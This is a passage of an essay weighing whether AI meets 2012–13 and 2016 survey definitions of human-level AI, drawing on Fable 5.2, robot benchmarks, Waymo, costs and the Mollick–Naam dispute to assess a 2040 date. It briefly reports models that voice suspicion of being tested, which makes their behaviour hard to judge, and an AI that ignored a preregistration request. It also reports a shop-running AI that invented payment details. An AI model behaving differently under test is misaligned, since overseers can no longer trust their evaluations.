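The first event may already have happened. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with file storage, windows and a login screen. One programmer would need far longer than a few weeks to do this. But this is a single example that the developer chose to publish, and operating systems are a well-documented kind of software. The second event has not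 happened by Anthropic's estimate of 26%, which is about half of the threshold.

### Robots and driverless cars

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and only 4% chose robotics. Yet their definition covers professions such as nursing and plumbing, which require a body.

General-purpose AI models have recently become much better at controlling robots. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically for robots, according to the Anthropic announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic says the model also improved on tasks it was never explicitly trained on. If that is right, progress in software can carry over to physical work, and robots may not need a separate breakthrough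 for each job.

But controlling a simulated robot is a limited test, because a real robot has to cope with worn parts and slippery objects and can't undo a mistake. Anthropic's demonstrations with real robots included drawing a picture, which is much less demanding than a day's work in a kitchen or on a building site.

Driverless cars show how long it can take to automate even one physical occupation. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. By November 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

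Waymo's driverless cars still can't do all of a taxi driver's job. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. Few taxi companies would keep a driver who was very safe in town but could not be trusted on a freeway. As in Epoch's trial, the cars did well on average but still needed a person for unusual cases.

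### Cost and supervision

Only the 2016 definition requires machines to be cheaper than people, and the freelance projects show why a cheap attempt doesn't always save money. The 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each. Suppose that a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer whenever the AI fails. At a success rate of 15.8%, the client avoids paying a freelancer often enough to save an average of

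0.158 × $600 ≈ $95 per project.

The client therefore gains only if the AI's attempt and the checking together cost less than $95. The freelancers' work was worth about $24 an hour, so $95 would pay for about four hours of checking on a 25-hour project, leaving nothing for the AI. If the AI succeeded half the time, the client could spend up to $300.

Models of similar ability can differ greatly in price. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting, which probably widened the cost gap. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks.

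In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used AI that would cost $2,400 a day at list prices, more than most employees earn in a day. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. An assistant this valuable may still need a researcher to direct it.

The 2016 definition also requires machines to work unaided. In September, OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. TechRadar reports that work that looked finished could also contain serious mistakes. Such mistakes take extra effort to find because someone has to check the good work as well as the bad.

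On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must be at least 62.5%, and it can be at most

0.625^(1/5) ≈ 91%.

The upper limit would apply if every question were equally hard for the model. Even then, a user who asked each question once would get wrong answers to about one in eleven, and could not be sure which answers were wrong.

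Supervisors also have to make sure that the model has understood the request. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz collected users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and concluded that it could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. Tests also may not show how a model will behave at work. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that Anthropic's newest models more often voice suspicion that they are being tested than its other recent models did, and that the company says this makes their behaviour in real conditions harder to assess.

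### The dispute over whether human-level AI has arrived

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because its abilities are uneven.

Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering all 35 major works on the syllabus and what Auden had written about them. Mollick found no major errors, nor did other AI models, and he thought the project would have taken people months. Fable also found a research question about company registration fees, gathered the data and wrote a paper estimating that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick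 spent less than an hour on the paper and judged it better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

Fable's failures were mostly of taste and judgement. The first version of the course was accurate but joyless. Fable could fix its problems within minutes, but had not noticed them itself. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. Fable also did not preregister the study, although Mollick had asked it to.

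The claim that human-level AI exists is stronger on a generous reading of "typical human" in the 2012–13 definition. One expert told Müller and Bostrom that it was impossible to say what a typical human is. If the phrase means an ordinary adult with no training in the profession, AI already does better in a great many office jobs, because most adults could not draft a commercial contract or write a statistics paper. If it means a typical worker in that profession, which is the more natural reading, AI does worse on most of the freelance projects.

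Physical work remains an obstacle even on the generous reading. An untrained adult can clean a hotel room or stack shelves, but robots have not been shown to do such jobs reliably. Mollick says his definition excludes "most actual jobs", because computer work is only one part of them. If he is right, software without a capable body can't carry out most professions, however well it writes and reasons.

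Naam makes the best-documented case that AI is much less capable than forecasters assume, using the companies' own records of which tasks their agents finish. Naam argues that benchmarks mostly use tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers, so forecasts that extend benchmark trends go wrong in messy workplaces.

This argument depends on requiring 80% reliability, because at 50% OpenAI's agents have improved quickly on real work too. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed. His evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts of AGI within a year or two, but it doesn't show that progress on real work has stopped.

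Mollick and Naam could agree on every result so far and still disagree about human-level AI, partly because they care about different levels of reliability. Mollick was willing to give feedback and ask for another version, but an employer who wants to replace a worker needs the job done without that help, often for months. Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and produced a plausible plan, but he stopped it before it could sell anything.

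An earlier experiment shows what can go wrong after that point. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It sometimes invented the address for payments, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, but a written plan can't show whether they would avoid such mistakes over months of trading.

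Kan and colleagues deliberately left industries such as government and real estate out of their benchmark because AI is most valuable elsewhere. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but a claim about most professions also has to cover the ordinary ones. Average scores can also hide weaknesses. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article noted that GPT-5 scored 57% on a test of ten mental abilities, but only about 24% when the scoring penalised uneven results.

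Neither the freelance index nor Epoch's trial measures learning on the job, because both grade separate tasks. An employee who gets feedback on ten charts should draw the eleventh better. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style and still drew a cluttered graph, which suggests it was poor at this kind of learning. Frequent new versions partly make up for this weakness, as Epoch's top score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. But developers may not train a new version to follow one employer's preferences.

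Better definitions would settle only part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Which requirements remain, and the date of 2040

| Requirement | 2012–13 definition | 2016 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Office and professional work | Partly met | Unmet, though AI beats people at some tasks |
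| Research | Partly met, with people choosing most directions | Unmet |
| Physical work | Mostly unmet, with driving partly automated | Unmet |
| Cost | No requirement | Met for some tasks |
| Working unaided | Not stated | Met only for some tasks, mostly short or well defined |

Office work could improve far more slowly than it has recently and still be ready by 2040. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose from 0.025 / 0.975 to 0.158 / 0.842 in about eight months, an increase of about 7.3-fold. Reaching a 90% success rate, or odds of nine to one, would take another 48-fold increase. At the same pace, that would take

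8 × log(48) / log(7.3) ≈ 16 months,

which points to late 2027. Two data points can't support a forecast, and the last projects will probably be the hardest. But even at a tenth of that pace, AI would reach 90% in about 2039.

Whether AI meets the 2012–13 definition by 2040 therefore depends mainly on physical work. Robots would need to master only enough manual jobs for AI to be able to do most professions overall. If each occupation needs its own long project, as driving has, 2040 is too early. If general models like Fable 5.2 can learn to run robots in many jobs, AI could meet the definition well before then. The passage of time alone had lowered the survey's chance of human-level AI by 2040 from 50% to about 38%, but the progress in office work and research is a good reason to raise it again.

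The same progress is much weaker evidence about when AI will meet the 2016 definition, which it could still fail to meet in 2040 because of a few manual jobs.
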